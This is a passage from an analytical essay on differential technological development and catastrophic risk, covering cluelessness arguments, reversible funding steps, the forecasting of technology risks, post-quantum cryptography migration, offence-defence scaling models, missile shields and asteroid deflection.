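In his summary *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives the argument in three premises. First, a person is justified in preferring one action to another for everyone's sake only if she has grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. Second, she has no such grounds if her understanding of the actions' total consequences is too coarse. Third, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of every action is that coarse.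 He concludes that impartial concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer any action over any other.

The conclusion is extreme, but it doesn't favour inaction. If nobody can say whether funding P is better or worse than doing nothing, the comparison gives no reason to do nothing. DiGiovanni adds that other moral considerations, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

Some critics reply that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, because we don't know which are larger. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consideration should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. A commenter, Robi Rahman, responded that this would be good news, since we could then correct our estimates in the direction the new information indicates. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that the overall correction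 is ambiguous. He is right that not knowing the direction doesn't prove that the effects balance. But the objection works against a technology like P only if the imbalance is large enough to matter, and not knowing the direction doesn't prove that either.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for responses to the argument, objects instead that it is unclear where cluelessness begins. People make good decisions about ordinary matters without listing every possibility, so their understanding must become too coarse at some point. DiGiovanni puts that point where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks people can trust their judgement at a given scale if they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases.

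That concession matters because a technology's effect on catastrophic risk is a much smaller question than its effect on the good of everyone who will ever live. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes it hard to judge both how good one outcome is compared with another and how well an intervention steers towards the better one. If we take it as given that catastrophes are bad, only the second problem remains. For protective equipment against known kinds of virus, experience with similar equipment helps a good deal with that problem. We have much less experience to draw on for technologies whose effects depend on how future AI developers behave, so DiGiovanni's objection keeps most of its force there.

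*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another entry in the competition, rejects judging actions by the total welfare they are likely to produce and recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions. This makes the decision more manageable, but a funder choosing between P and Q still has to compare the reasons, some of which will be about distant consequences.

### Waiting and reversible steps

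A funder who distrusts every fixed choice can look for one that is easy to change. When the RAND researchers tested their method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, they found that no fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to adaptive ones. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives an example from climate policy, a "safety valve" that ensures emissions fall but keeps the reductions from becoming too expensive.

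If the funder in the invented example could choose after finding out whether developers would coordinate, it would choose Q in the coordinated worlds and P in the racing ones. That would remove 4, 3, 1 or 0.5 points, depending on the world. The average is 2.125, compared with 1.25 for choosing Q straight away, so keeping the option open is worth 0.875 points.

Waiting also delays the technology. If the delay reduces every effect by the same proportion, waiting is worthwhile only if at least 59% of each effect remains. That might be realistic when the hazard is decades away. If the hazard is two years away and finding out takes a year, the funder may do better to guess.

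The funder can often learn something without stopping work. The sharing system could begin with a few developers who already cooperate, and the funder could release the money in stages. Lempert and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations, or "signposts", would show that the plan needs to change. For Q, a signpost might be that a participant starts using shared findings to build a more powerful system. Agreeing on signposts matters because, they warn, decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive in order to put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else.

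Publishing a method is much harder to reverse than buying protective equipment, because a government can stop buying equipment but can't make people forget what they have read. Bostrom's 2002 paper, in a passage that Nielsen reproduces, says that once many people share a secret or a technology, it becomes "extremely hard to prevent further proliferation". This is a reason, when two projects look equally good on average, to begin with the one that releases less information.

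DiGiovanni doubts that keeping options open solves the problem of unawareness. Saving money for the future, or leaving decisions to better-informed successors, also has consequences that nobody can list. The successors might use the money badly, or the delay might let a danger grow. He accepts that people with far more evidence and better theories might be able to compare some actions, but he thinks reaching that point would be very hard.

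Reversible steps have a clearer advantage when the question is limited to catastrophic risk. A funder who can stop doesn't need to list every possible world beforehand, as long as the harm becomes visible while stopping still makes a difference. A pilot with five developers might reveal a misuse that nobody had imagined while only those five have the system. The pilot wouldn't protect against a harm that appears only after everyone has the system.

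## Can a technology's effect on risk be foreseen?

A pilot project protects a funder only if the harm appears while there is still time to stop. Otherwise someone has to judge the technology beforehand, and the record of such judgements is mixed. Sandberg describes some embarrassing failures, but he thinks some technologies are much easier to judge than others.

### When prediction is easier

Risk is easiest to foresee when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be far more destructive than a conventional one long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, an experiment designed to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible carries an obvious risk of accident and misuse.

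Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. The cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially, so Sandberg expects that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. People can also observe a technology's effects if it spreads slowly or reaches some places well before others. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to learn from crashes and design protection against them.

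Sandberg sets further conditions for backing a protective technology:

- It works mainly through direct effects. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge, because they have many uses and their effects set off further effects.
- It is simple, with a direct causal link to the danger.
- It spreads easily, so that people have it wherever they face the danger.
- Several evaluators assess it.
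- Its developers can make the protective technology itself safe.

He also asks whether research funding can speed up the technology. The answer affects whether the technology is worth backing, but not whether anyone can predict its effects.

The goal of making a technology spread easily conflicts somewhat with the goal of predicting its effects. A vaccine that took thirty years to reach most people would give researchers plenty of time to study it, but would protect few people in the meantime. Starting small and expanding quickly once the early results are in partly resolves this conflict.

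Sandberg wants several evaluators mainly because a good project then needs only one supporter. Suppose nine funders judge a project independently, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the project is good, the chance that all nine reject it is about one in two million. But if it is harmful, the chance that at least one funds it is 87%. To avoid that, the funders have to pool their judgements. A majority of the nine would approve the harmful project only about 2% of the time.

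The 2% figure assumes that the funders make mistakes independently, but experts who rely on the same research may make the same mistakes. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) gives the example of lead. In the 1930s, one leading authority's findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Asking nine experts who all relied on his findings would have been little better than asking him alone.

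### Three rules for technological fixes

Sandberg takes three further tests from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who published them in *Nature* in 2008. According to the news release *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008), they wanted to help policy makers decide where to apply a technological fix and what to expect from it.

1. The technology must contain most of the mechanism that solves the problem.
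2. People must be able to assess its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson developed the rules by comparing childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Hill explains in *Three rules for technological fixes* that both have attracted extensive research, but innovation has been much more productive in vaccination. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, and doctors can count how many people still catch the disease. A reading scheme's results depend heavily on the teacher and the class, and people disagree about what counts as reading well.

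Sandberg adapts the rules to protective technologies. If the worry about a technology is that its effects are irreversible, a simple way to undo them is a good fix. Human enhancement is much harder to assess, because people disagree about what counts as an improvement. A defence that needs entirely new tools may arrive too late, fail, or be too specialised to spread.

However, the rules help predict whether a technology will solve a given problem, not whether it will cause another one. The machine gun satisfied all three if the problem was how to stop advancing infantry. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) suggest using the rules to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing between them. This seems right, because failing the rules is a reason to doubt that a project will work, but a project that passes could still do more harm than good.

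### A test case: post-quantum cryptography

Sandberg's clearest example is post-quantum cryptography, encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Much of the internet still relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which are secure because ordinary computers can't solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), by Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, explains that quantum computers are worse than ordinary ones at most tasks but would be very good at breaking these methods. In October 2025 they were still far from doing so, and the largest number anyone had factored on one without cheating was 15.

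The danger follows from a defining feature, so cryptographers could identify it without knowing how anyone would build a large enough quantum computer. The date is much harder to predict, because progress sometimes comes in large jumps. In 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney cut the estimated number of qubits (quantum bits) needed to break a standard RSA key from about 20 million to under one million. Cloudflare estimates that if the number of qubits in the best machines doubled every year and a half, his work alone would move the date when RSA is broken from 2052 to 2045. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* (2026) reports that some industry leaders, including Google, think it could happen as early as 2029, while many experts say the 2030s.

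The defence also has to be in use well before the machine is built, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital sends a record encrypted with the old methods in 2026 and needs it to stay secret until 2046. An attacker who copied the record could read it with a quantum computer built in 2040.

#### Standards and migration

The standardised core that Sarewitz and Nelson look for already exists. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published three post-quantum standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which show who issued a message or piece of software and whether anyone has altered it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are grids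 of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics. NIST has also chosen HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, and in May 2026 it advanced nine more signature schemes to a third round of evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

Replacing the old methods is taking much longer than designing the new ones. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) sets out the timetable that NIST published in October 2026. NIST will deprecate the old public-key methods after 2030, which means that anyone still using them must accept the risk. It will disallow them under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must adopt the new methods for establishing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Past transitions of this kind have taken 10 to 20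 years. On 3 December 2026 NIST announced that it would speed up the timetable but gave no new dates.

Post-quantum cryptography therefore only partly meets the condition about ease of spread. In December 2026 it protected 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare, up from just over half in October 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that only 18% of origin servers, the machines where websites keep their content, supported it. The certificates that prove a website's identity still used the old methods. A browser company can update millions of users at once, but some devices have signature checks built into their hardware, which nobody can change after purchase.

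#### How sure can anyone be that the new methods are secure?

Cryptographers can show that a scheme resists every known attack, but they can't show that nobody will find a better one. By 2026, HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that the company's AI model Mythos then improved the best known attack in 60 hours, effectively halving the strength of HAWK's keys.

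Another of Anthropic's models discovered a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Anthropic published the attack on 30 November 2026. Independent reviewers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack was completely impractical because it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. A group of 21 cryptographers found that, at the key sizes people use, it would take more resources than known attacks. They added that improvements to the attack could change their assessment.

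Developers can help by making the protective technology itself safer. NIST permits hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids need more computing power but protect against a mistake in the new method. Five months before Anthropic's result, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had objected to dropping a widely deployed safeguard that adds little computation from systems that use ML-KEM, and had warned that the scheme offers more possible lines of attack than many readers realise. The 21 cryptographers recommended hybrids that rest on different kinds of mathematics, and systems whose operators can replace a broken scheme quickly.

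The old methods may face a threat that the original forecast left out. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies didn't name the systems, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If the old methods are among those systems, the case for replacing them no longer depends only on when someone builds a large quantum computer.

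There are strong grounds for predicting that post-quantum cryptography will make mass decryption less likely. Its effect on *total* catastrophic risk is less certain, because encryption protects terrorists as well as power grids. Sandberg himself lists encryption among the technologies whose overall effect people still dispute, and the US government tried to limit its spread in the 1990s because of concerns about crime and national security. But post-quantum cryptography mostly preserves secrecy that people already have, so its advocates need only show that suddenly losing much of that secrecy would be dangerous, whether or not encryption has been good for the world. The loss very probably would be dangerous, because it would expose banks, software updates and military networks all at once.

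### Predictions that went wrong

When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would "make war impossible". Sandberg notes that people have made many similar claims for new weapons. The gun's direct effect, letting a few soldiers kill many people quickly, was easy to predict. Maxim's claim also required governments to foresee the slaughter and decide not to fight. Someone using Sandberg's conditions would have doubted that claim, while trusting the prediction about the gun's direct effect.

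Soviet military censors failed to foresee how Pyotr Ufimtsev's research would be used. In the 1960s he worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials thought the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it openly. American engineers then translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

The case poses a problem for Sandberg's account. The purpose of such surfaces was to hide from radar, and the censors' job was to spot military uses. A risk that follows from a technology's defining feature may be easy to foresee in principle, but the people responsible for spotting it can still miss it.

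Two stories aren't enough to show how often predictions fail, especially as people tend to remember surprising stories. Nielsen recommends in-depth historical surveys of which technologies had unexpected consequences. These surveys would also need to include predictions that came true.

Bostrom's 2002 recommendation of surveillance is harder to judge, because nobody has shown that he was wrong. He grouped it with information technology and ways of enhancing human intelligence. He argued that these technologies could make people smarter and make it more feasible to enforce necessary regulation, so there was a strong initial case for pursuing them "as vigorously as possible". Nielsen disagrees, noting that many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny. He has considered whether someone could design a provably beneficial version, but calls the idea speculative.

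Surveillance does badly on the condition about direct effects because a camera network prevents an attack only if the authority running it looks for attackers and acts on what it finds. The same authority could use the network to look for its political opponents instead. Predicting the effect on risk therefore requires predicting how governments will behave for as long as the network exists.

Nielsen also suspects that these lists reflect the worries of their time. In 2002, more people publicly feared nanotechnology than superintelligence. Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period between self-replicating nanomachines and defences against them. By 2024, more people publicly feared superintelligence. Nielsen also objects to Bostrom's argument, because superintelligence would make the period before defences exist more dangerous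 if it helped attackers more than defenders.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling connect the second half of the dilemma to what Collingridge called entrenchment. For example, experts agree that the RSA cryptosystem needs replacing and already have replacements, but the work will take many years because so many other systems depend on it.

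Differential technological development is especially exposed to this problem because it requires people to act early, when they know least. The features Sandberg lists can help. For instance, people could have made the argument from nuclear energy before anyone built a bomb. Collingridge also thought people could learn from earlier decisions about similar technologies, even if they knew little about how the new one would work in practice.

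But much of his answer was to choose technologies that are cheap and quick to correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When this cost is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a wrong decision then loses less money. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure, even if this meant losing some economies of scale. The same principle applies to post-quantum systems whose operators can swap one algorithm for another.

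Collingridge also warned that a forecast can help make itself come true. For example, energy planners assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations just in case. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast looks correct. Someone who later compares the forecast with actual demand will overestimate the planners' ability to predict.

Learning from mistakes works poorly when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Collingridge advised against decisions that people can't take in small steps, which for a self-spreading organism would mean not releasing it.

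How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, a funder does more good than harm on average as long as more than half of its approvals are right. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm, more than about 91% of them have to be right. A rough judgement might therefore be enough to justify funding a system that its operators can switch off, but far from enough to justify publishing a method that anyone could misuse.

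### Is the category too vague to guide funding?

Nielsen's main challenge is that well-informed people disagree about technologies such as brain-computer interfaces, which some call "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. One argument for calling the interfaces defensive is that they might put people on a more equal footing with future superintelligent machines.

Another of his examples is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Bostrom used it in his 2019 paper to illustrate what not to develop, while many people see it as a way to limit the damage from climate change. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the upper atmosphere, has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large part of the world's population.

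Funders increasingly use the category of differentially safety-advancing technologies to decide what to support, and Nielsen worries that they could create more problems than they solve if they classify technologies wrongly. He wonders whether differential technological development is defined well enough to be useful, and admits that it is tempting to give up on long-range foresight and respond only to problems that are imminent or very well understood. He reaches no firm conclusion, but plans to look for a better category.

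People disagree partly because the labels are too broad. Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering that would let "random individuals" make drastic changes to the climate on their own. Someone who supports a programme under international control could agree with him. An implant that only its user can control is also a different proposal from one that a company can adjust remotely. The question is easier to answer when it is about a specific design and who would control it.

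Knowing who will use a technology doesn't always show whether it will raise or lower risk. Particles released to cool the planet might cause the monsoon to fail no matter who released them. Research on a safer design may also advance a more dangerous one, in which case the funder has to judge both.

#### Many cases are clear

One reply to Nielsen is that the category can be useful even if some technologies are hard to classify. Sandberg considers it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin would be roughly negative.

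Nielsen already grants that technologies in use are often easy to classify, but the category was meant to guide decisions about new ones. Post-quantum cryptography is a better example, because its developers began before anyone had built the kind of quantum computer it protects against.

The reply is strongest for a funder choosing what to accelerate. That funder doesn't have to classify brain-computer interfaces if there are enough clear cases to spend the budget on. A government deciding whether to slow their development can't avoid classifying them as easily, because allowing the research to continue is also a decision.

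Sandberg adds that people often disagree about a technology's consequences but disagree less about what makes things safer. This holds for seat belts but much less for missile shields, which some analysts thought would make nuclear war more likely.

#### Verdicts can change

Another reply is that a funder can correct a mistaken judgment later, through the regular re-evaluation that Nielsen recommends. He suggests prediction markets might help. Markets could forecast early signs of trouble, such as whether developers will misuse shared findings, but nobody could collect on a correct bet on human extinction.

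Revising a verdict is much less useful once the work is public. If the Soviet censors had changed their minds about Ufimtsev's book after it reached the United States, they couldn't have done anything. So the possibility of revision is a reason to accept some uncertainty only about projects that are easy to stop.

### Whose safety counts?

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether particles in the upper atmosphere would weaken the monsoon, and better evidence could reduce the disagreement. But even if everyone agreed that geoengineering would save many lives worldwide and cause crop failures in India, they could still disagree about whether it made the world safer. Johnston (2018) argues that engineers should consider people who don't benefit from a technology, including marginal groups and future generations, as well as its intended users.

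In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treats developments as neutral for security if they help attack and defence equally, unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case he counts them as an advantage over potential enemies. A reader in a potential enemy country would presumably consider the same developments dangerous.

Measuring total catastrophic risk removes this ambiguity, because moving a danger from one country to another doesn't reduce the total. But people can still disagree about how to compare different catastrophes. Suppose two people agree that a surveillance system would lower the chance of a devastating pandemic by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of a permanent tyranny by 3. One considers the two outcomes equally bad, and so concludes that the system does more harm than good. The other thinks the tyranny would be only half as bad as the pandemic,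 and so counts the 3 points as 1.5 and concludes the opposite. More evidence about surveillance wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Collingridge expected experts to take opposite sides in a controversy, but hoped that appealing to shared values could reconcile them. Genus and Stirling note that people often dispute those values too, and that Collingridge didn't explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology.

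A practical way to find the source of a disagreement is to ask both sides roughly how likely they think each outcome is. If their estimates differ, it makes sense to look for more evidence. If their estimates are similar but their verdicts differ, the dispute is about how much each outcome matters and to whom, and technical experts have no special authority to settle it. Nielsen doesn't give estimates from the people who called brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive or obviously offensive, so they could be disagreeing about the facts, whose safety matters, or both.

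## When does a defensive technology help an attacker?

A shield protects a soldier from arrows, but it also lets him approach a city wall that archers would otherwise keep him from reaching. Whether shields make the city safer depends on who carries them and for what purpose.

Strategists therefore study the offence-defence balance, which compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take land, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. That figure depends on the particular opponents and their aims, so it can't be worked out from a piece of equipment alone. A fortress might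 make one border very hard to cross and also free its owner's army to invade across another.

### What happens when both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how an attacker's success changes as both attacker and defender invest more. They describe a contest by a function, E[S] = F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success (S) for any investment by the attacker (A) and the defender (D). They do not assume that if an attacker's $3 million overcomes a defender's $1 million, then $6 million overcomes $2 million.

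Their main example is a ground invasion. In their illustrative version, the attacker could strike at any of ten points along a border. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Only one attacking unit can usefully fight at each point, because units in a denser force obstruct each other and are easier to hit. Defenders fight from cover, so each defending unit destroys two attacking units. The force that breaks through at a point is the number of attacking units there minus twice the number of defending units, or zero if that is negative.

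The table applies this to armies of different sizes.

| Defender's force | Force that breaks through if the attacker has an equal army | Army the attacker needs to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | No army is large enough |

With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. If both armies double, the attacker strikes two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through, so the increase helps the attacker. At four units each, the attacker strikes four points but loses 0.8 at each. At five, the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to destroy the largest force that can fight there. Adding attackers then doesn't help, because no point has room for a larger force.

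Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growth in both sides' resources helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Larger armies initially let the attacker exploit gaps in the defence, but eventually the defender has enough troops to fill them. They suggest that France's Maginot Line failed while there were still gaps to fill. France didn't extend its fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have done better. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of attackers and defenders searching for unknown software flaws.

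In the table, both armies grow. If only the defender's army grows, the attacker never does better. So in this model, new defensive equipment can help attackers only if they also gain from it or respond by investing more.

#### When defence never catches up

Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops almost everything there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
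- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

The second is the most likely to fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and 80% of the interceptors work, 2 missiles out of 10 will get through, or 20 out of 100. Even with an unlimited supply, the ship probably couldn't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would interfere with one another. So growth on both sides probably favours the attacker at any scale. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider that far from certain.

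The models are simple and allow only one round of fighting, for example, although Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold under more realistic assumptions. The models also leave open whether an advantage for attackers makes war more likely. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks the more basic question of whether any meaningful offence-defence balance substantially affects how likely and how severe wars are.

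Even a real shift towards defence might make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defenders have a large advantage, because modest forces are enough to keep the peace. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. States do worst in between, where they need large forces to deter attacks and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A technology that helps defenders a little could therefore leave everyone worse off if attackers started with a large advantage. The paper measures the welfare of states, but the size of wars matters even more for catastrophic risk.

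### A missile shield

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula for missile defence that also helps explain why a national shield can be dangerous. If an attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender divides *D* interceptors equally among them, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and *Q* is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it.

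Suppose two rivals, East and West, have 100 missiles each. West builds a shield of 100 interceptors, each of which works half the time. Assume that any missile the shield misses will hit a city.

1. If East strikes first with all 100 missiles, West can fire one interceptor at each, and 50 missiles land.
2. If West strikes first, it might destroy 90 of East's missiles before they leave the ground. East retaliates with the other 10. West can now fire ten interceptors at each, so a missile has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. The expected number of hits is 0.01.
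3. Without the shield, all 10 would have landed, and the prospect of losing ten cities would probably have deterred West from striking.

The shield halves the damage West suffers if East strikes first, and prevents almost all the damage from East's retaliation if West strikes first. East may not believe that West plans to attack, but in a crisis it can't be sure. East also has a reason to fire first, because its missiles are much more useful before a Western strike than after one.

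According to Nielsen, critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), the shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, argued that it would make the country less vulnerable to retaliation, and so more able and more likely to strike first. It might also have provoked the Soviet Union into a surprising and badly thought-out response.

If harm is proportional to the number of missiles that land, a shield that halves the damage from an Eastern strike but doubles the chance of one leaves the expected harm unchanged. But 50 nuclear missiles hitting cities would already be a catastrophe. If what matters is the chance of a catastrophe, halving the number that land gains almost nothing, and even a small rise in the chance of war could outweigh that gain.

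Whether the shield helps an attacker depends largely on its size. With only 10 interceptors, West would still stop a single missile launched by accident about 999 times in 1,000. But if East retaliated with 10 missiles, 5 would land, so West would still have a strong reason not to strike first. A small shield can therefore guard against accidents while leaving deterrence mostly intact, though it would be hard to convince East that the shield will stay small.

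Whether missile defense helps an attacker also depends on what it protects. Interceptors placed around a country's missile bases but not its cities help its missiles survive an attack. That strengthens its ability to retaliate without making its own first strike much safer.

### A second-strike force

A second-strike force is one that can survive an attack and retaliate. East could build one by moving 40 of its 100 missiles onto submarines that West can't find. If West again destroys nine-tenths of the missiles on land, East has 6 left there and 40 at sea. When East fires these 46, about 10 get through West's shield of 100 interceptors. The same number would have landed if West had never built the shield and East had kept all its missiles on land.

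The submarines remove West's reason to attack, even though East hasn't added any missiles and the submarines don't protect anyone from an explosion. They also give East less reason to hurry. If its radar shows an attack that might be a false alarm, East can wait to find out, because it will still be able to respond.

This is why people can reasonably call the same force offensive or defensive. It lowers the chance of a deliberate first strike, but it can make a war worse if one happens. Without West's shield, 46 missiles would land after a Western strike, compared with 10 before East had submarines. The force lowers catastrophic risk if it prevents more wars than it causes (for instance, through an unauthorised launch). If ten destroyed cities are already a catastrophe, the chance of war matters more than the number of extra missiles.

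Submarines can also sail close to an enemy's coast and fire with little warning, which would make them useful for a first strike. According to Nielsen, whether the force is mainly offensive or defensive depends partly on how easily it can be repurposed in this way. A missile with a short flight time and enough accuracy to destroy other missiles on the ground is more threatening than a slower, less accurate one, even if both could survive an attack and retaliate equally well.

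### Turning asteroids away

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone able to defend Earth by turning an asteroid away could also turn one towards it. They warned that developing this capability prematurely could create a greater danger than the asteroids themselves.

To save Earth from an asteroid heading for its centre, someone has to move the asteroid sideways by one Earth radius, about 6,400 km. The same push could make an asteroid hit Earth if it would otherwise have missed the surface by up to one radius. A circle with twice Earth's radius has four times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about three asteroids miss by that distance or less for every one that hits. If people could move asteroids by ten radii, an attacker could redirect about 120 asteroids towards Earth for every one that would hit naturally. The extra power would help defenders who had little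 warning, but it would also give attackers many more opportunities.

The natural risk is also very small. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across will hit Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. Astronomers had already found about 95% of the asteroids of this size near Earth, and none was on course to hit it. A perfect deflection system could remove only that 1 in 120,000 risk, so it would raise total risk if it created a greater chance of someone causing a similar impact through war, malice or a mining accident.

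Ord considers an impact caused by misuse extremely unlikely, but he thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact, because we would need great confidence to say that any human danger is less likely than something so improbable. This doesn't establish that misuse is the bigger risk, since there are good reasons to think its probability is tiny too.

An asteroid makes a poor weapon. It might take years to arrive, and other countries could see it coming and might be able to push it away again. A state that can reach an asteroid probably has faster ways to destroy an enemy. Ord notes that some methods, such as nuclear explosions, could knock an asteroid off course but couldn't direct it at a particular country, which might make them the safest to develop. That makes them less useful in a war, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to kill everyone and doesn't care where the asteroid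 lands.

In September 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of just under 12 hours by about 33 minutes. Debris thrown off by the impact added to the push, making it about 3.6 times as strong as the spacecraft's momentum alone would have produced. That number is uncertain because nobody knows the asteroid's density precisely.

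The test makes deflection of small asteroids much more credible. It doesn't provide a way to steer asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, since one 1 km across with the same density as the test's target would have about 300 times its mass. The unpredictable push from debris is also a bigger problem for an attacker than for a defender. A defender only needs the asteroid to miss and can push harder than necessary to be safe, but an attacker has to make it hit a target that is moving around the Sun.

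The case for developing deflection technology early is still weak for large asteroids. Astronomers would probably see one coming decades ahead, leaving time to develop the technology then. Having it earlier would add little protection and give people more years to misuse it. Finding the remaining asteroids is a better investment because it shows whether any need to be deflected. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, since astronomers might see them only a year or two before impact.

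### Protection that works whoever holds it

A missile shield is dangerous partly because its effects depend on its owner's intentions. Buterin's d/acc is meant to avoid technologies of this kind. He set out the idea in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His update, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

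A technology must shift the offence-defence balance towards defence without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin wants protection that doesn't depend on "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge. An air filter that removes viruses from a room is a good example, because it protects the people inside whatever their politics, and a government that controls it gains very little power over them.

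A technology that meets the second condition is attractive to a funder comparing possible worlds, because nobody knows who will be powerful in thirty years and the technology should do roughly as well whoever it is.

Buterin thinks decentralisation and stronger defence support each other. Where attacking is easy, people live under constant threat until someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently, so power doesn't stay spread out for long unless defence is also strengthened. He also rejects combining decentralised defence with much slower technological progress, because delay does great harm and whoever secretly keeps advancing will get ahead.

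#### The cost of a protector

Central control can provide real protection. Buterin mentions a hypothetical scheme from Bostrom's 2019 paper in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads encrypted sound and video for machines to interpret. It might catch a terrorist working alone on a biological weapon, but it could also make a tyranny permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe.

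Buterin adds that the authority may cause the danger it is supposed to prevent. He says Covid may have come from research that several governments funded, but this is weak evidence because the virus's origin is still disputed. He gives a stronger example in the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. An error by a body that everyone relies on can affect precautions everywhere.

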